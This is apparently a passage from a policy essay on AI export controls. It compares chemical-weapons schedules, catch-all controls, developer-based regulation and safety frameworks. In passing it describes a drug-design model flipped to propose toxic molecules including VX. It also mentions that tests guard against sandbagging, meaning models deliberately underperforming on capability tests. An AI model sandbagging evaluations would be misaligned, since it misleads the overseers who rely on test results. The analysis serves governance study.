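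Inspectors need the lists because they cannot tell from a purpose which plant to visit. Factory managers also need to know whether to file a declaration this year, and a rule covering "any toxic chemical" would require one from almost every factory. Plants outside the three schedules come under a rule that managers can apply too. India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, describes a fourth category for factories that make unscheduled organic chemicals, with a special group for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The treaty sets the thresholds at 200 tonnes a year for the category as a whole and 30 tonnes for a chemical in the special group. These factories may make nothing dangerous, but some could switch to making dangerous chemicals. The tonnage threshold works much like a compute threshold for AI models, as a simple way to choose where to look.

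The criterion banned the Novichok nerve agents without a list. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, rejected the idea that these agents fell into a gap in the Convention, because the ban covered them and the schedules "never could be" comprehensive. Pearson was right about the law, and the Salisbury attack 16 years later was illegal for this reason. But Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the schedules stayed the same from April 1997 to June 2020, so for 23 years inspectors were not looking for most of these agents.

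The new entries still left out some Novichoks, even though the first proposal alone, which became their core, covered about 300 billion possible molecules by Kelle's count. In August 2020, less than three months after the entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that the OPCW reported was not on the schedules. Kelle concludes that lists are inherently limited as a way to carry out a general ban, and recommends that the Convention's members reaffirm and clarify the criterion.

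A similar rule for AI could forbid anyone to develop, supply or use a model for making weapons of mass destruction or attacking hospitals and power grids. It would not depend on any of the three conditions for listing, and it would cover an ability nobody had noticed as soon as someone set out to misuse it. Part of this is already law, since the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids helping anyone in any way to make chemical weapons, and its members must apply that ban to people on their territory.

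The condition on types and quantities is much harder to carry over to AI models, because a hospital and a poisoner can hold the same weights and each needs only one copy. The nearest equivalent is the kind of access someone has. A company that answers customers' questions about parcels has no obvious need for a model without refusals, or one it has fine-tuned on virology. An inspector could reasonably ask about such access, but would first need capability tests to find out how much it adds to what the model can do.

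Inspectors also rely on outward signs of weapons work, which AI may make less reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that automated laboratories and remote access could reduce the need for human expertise and so change the usual indicators of chemical weapons work. They recommended developing indicators of AI misuse and sharing them with governments. They acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern such misuse, although it could contribute to certification standards.

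### What an exporter has to know

Catch-all controls apply much the same idea to exports, since they depend on what the exporter knows about how the item will be used. The item does not have to be discrete or fixed in function, and nobody has to recognise it at the border, but the exporter does have to know something about its customer.

CSET explains that exporters must also look for "red flags", or odd circumstances in a transaction, and resolve any suspicion before they ship. A seller of vacuum pumps might notice that a bakery has ordered one built for corrosive gases. The developer of a closed-weight model sees accounts and conversations instead of orders, and far more of them. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 want help with a weapon. A monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, which is about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged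 users want help with a weapon, so a flag alone falls far short of the high probability that the law counts as knowledge. A flag is still a reason to investigate, and a large company could have people review 10,000 accounts.

Catch-all controls therefore suit closed-weight models fairly well, provided the developer counts as an exporter and keeps the records. They do little about open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights does not know who downloads them, and publication generally takes technology outside the regulations.

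Another set of American rules reaches further because it applies to people's activities instead of items. According to CSET, a "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident, an American company or anyone in the country) needs a licence to support work on weapons of mass destruction anywhere in the world. Support includes making a shipment easier or providing a service. The rule applies even if the model is foreign or open source. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security to extend such controls to support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. CSET suggested using this power if officials could not define clear technical thresholds for AI systems, and officials are now roughly in that position.

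However, these rules have large gaps. CSET points out that they don't apply to a company unless it knows about a dangerous use or the Bureau has told it of one. They also don't cover foreigners abroad who use foreign technology, such as a foreign weapons programme that runs a foreign open-weight model on its own computers.

Catch-all rules also need agreement on which uses are wrong. That agreement exists for weapons of mass destruction but mostly not for AI in conventional military systems, according to SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann, who mentions the continuing debate about systems that select targets. Brockmann suggests that governments state which uses should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and buyers. The common international standard currently covers military uses only in countries under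 a United Nations arms embargo.

Before officials can warn a company about a particular model, they need to know enough about models' capabilities to decide which ones deserve a warning. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that the US government already tests leading models, sometimes with their safeguards removed. The government has not published which findings lead to which restrictions. A catch-all rule lets it act without such a standard, which is convenient in an emergency but leaves developers unsure which models will be restricted.

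### Rules for the developer

Banking and insurance supervisors oversee whole companies, partly because the products change faster than anyone could approve them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose the same for AI. The rules would apply to a company based on characteristics such as its annual spending on AI research or computing, regardless of the properties of any one model. They expected the United States to have between five and ten leading developers.

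A company is easier to define than a model. It has a legal identity and accounts that an auditor can check, and its duties continue while its models change. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example that would be hard to handle under any rule based on models. A developer uses a regulated model to invent a more efficient design, then trains a new model with too little computation to reach the threshold. It is unclear whether the new model should inherit the old one's status, or whether it matters how much the developer's human researchers contributed. Rules that apply to the developer avoid these questions because the same company made both models.

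Rules for the developer can also apply from the start, while an export control has nothing to act on until something leaves the company. This is an advantage because dangerous abilities are likely to appear earlier, during training. The rules can cover matters that are not properties of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of secret training methods and the risk that an employee sabotages a safety system.

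A spending threshold identifies developers that can build a leading model, but acquiring one dangerous ability takes less. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model, or distils a closed one, would stay well under any threshold meant for five to ten firms. A foreign developer might spend enough to meet the threshold and still be outside regulators' reach. Regulators would also have to add up the spending of related companies, or a developer could avoid the threshold by splitting into several small ones.

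Ball and Ramakrishnan also deliberately leave open what a covered company must do. They argue that the main task for now is to help governments and the public learn what the risks are. This focus is sensible, because the developer has the weights, training records and staff to test a model properly. Measuring capabilities would then be one of the company's first duties. Before officials could turn the scheme into an export control, they would still have to decide who may receive which of the company's models.

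### Safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

The safety frameworks that developers write for themselves are the closest thing to a working list of AI capabilities. A framework describes abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon, and explains how the company will test for them. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to do something similar. Signing is voluntary, but it gives them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

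These thresholds can be vaguer than a list entry because the developer applies them to its own model, with full access and weeks to do it. Crossing one normally leads to more safeguards, so a false alarm does less harm than a blocked export would.

On elicitation, the texts come close to defining capability as the best result within a budget. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says its tests should approximate what the expected attacker could get out of the model. Testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they consider fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. The framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability.

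The European Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Testers must match what misusers could realistically manage and the tools that ordinary users will have, and they must take steps against sandbagging. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for abilities the tests missed and for later improvements.

The rules on retesting differ. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, even if the company had trained nothing larger. Under the European Code, a developer has to update its report to the Commission when it has reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold, for example because the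 model has gained new tools. For its most capable models, it must do so at least every six months, with some exceptions, which is far faster than the 27 months it took to list the Novichoks.

An exporter could not apply such rules to someone else's model. Two honest laboratories could disagree about what counts as "state of the art" or "realistic". The developers also wrote the American frameworks and can rewrite them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. The two companies' testing rules described here predate those changes.

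By August 2026 three American states had laws that required safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules. But ARI complains that no American law requires a framework to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments. ARI's account is an opponent's, though the changes at Anthropic fit it. A threshold that the developer can move works well as an internal warning, but a government would be unwise to rely on it alone.

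### List entries for specialised models

Brockmann suggests new entries for sensitive kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, which would use the ordinary control list where it works best. An entry could cover software that searches a database of a million faces, finds the right person at least 99% of the time, and names someone in no more than 0.1% of searches for people who are not in the database (these numbers are invented). Without the 0.1% limit, software could improve its score by always returning a name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested such software from many developers for years on common sets of images, so its tests could be a starting point for agreed test conditions.

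This entry meets the three conditions about as well as the one for drones. The product is discrete, a laboratory can measure it, and a buyer is unlikely to turn a poor system into an excellent one without a lot of data and work. But the drafters would have to describe the result instead of the technique. Wang and colleagues note that European rules on genetically modified crops applied to one method, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky. The short-lived American entry for geospatial software was open to the same kind of evasion because it depended on the software having a graphical interface.

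Some specialised models are easier to repurpose than they look. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment with their drug-design model, which normally penalised molecules for predicted toxicity. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work. But drug companies need models that can identify toxic molecules in order to avoid them, so a control-list entry for models with that ability would cover much of the pharmaceutical industry.

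General-purpose models also complicate narrow entries. A general model that accepts images might meet the performance threshold for facial recognition after some fine-tuning. If the entry covers any software that performs that well, developers of general models have to test for it, and they again face all the questions about prompts, scaffolds and budgets. If it covers only software "specially designed" to recognise faces, a buyer can use a general model instead. For now, the specialised product is probably cheaper and better for a police force that wants to search millions of photographs, so the entry has some practical value, but that could change as general models improve.

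### Precaution, uses or narrower lists

Some people who accept that capabilities are hard to list would control general models more broadly. Hoefer describes this as a capability-based approach, in which a sensitive ability justifies control even if other models have it too. Hoefer contrasts this with controlling only models that add materially to what an adversary can already get. The case for broader control is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Latent capabilities strengthen this case, because a model that fails a test for an ability may still have it.

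Nearly every leading model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so this broad approach has no obvious limit. Brockmann warns that controls on all transfers of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. They would also deny little to an adversary who can download a comparable model. Hoefer adds that the broad approach is easier to administer, since officials don't have to track what is available around the world, and that agencies may gradually adopt it for this reason alone. The argument from irreversibility is more convincing for releasing weights than for giving access to a closed-weight model, although a developer that withdraws access cannot take back what users have already learned or distilled.

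Wang and colleagues favour regulating what people do with AI. A single model can write a children's story, draft a contract and check code, and these uses share little except technical properties such as the model's size. Rules based on those properties apply to every use but, in their view, address very little. Lending, copyright and weapons already have their own laws and experts. A rule about use also applies to what someone actually does, so nobody has to predict the model's abilities.

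Rules about use work on people who intend to obey the law. Someone planning a nerve agent attack is already committing a far more serious crime than misusing software, and a penalty afterwards does not help the victims. Wang and colleagues accept this to a degree. They would allow rules based on technical properties if rules about use were impractical, if the risk was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweighed the harm. Help with weapons of mass destruction may well meet these conditions, so their position leaves room for some control of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute that regulating uses is less burdensome, because it can impose costs on every business that adopts AI and so discourage adoption.

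A more modest conclusion is that control lists should cover only specialised models and weights. An exporter can tell whether it is sending a named file abroad, or whether its facial recognition software passes a published test, and a court can check the answer. On this view, an entry that exporters cannot apply is worse than no entry, because it penalises honest companies for guessing wrong and misleads officials about what they have controlled. Brockmann's proposals are closest to this view, although Brockmann treats export controls as one tool among several.

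The main objection to listing specific model weights is that it leaves out the case that worried the US government in June 2026, a general-purpose model that foreign customers reach through an account. Officials would still need capability tests to choose which weights to list, but they could run them before writing the entry, so an exporter would only have to recognise the file.
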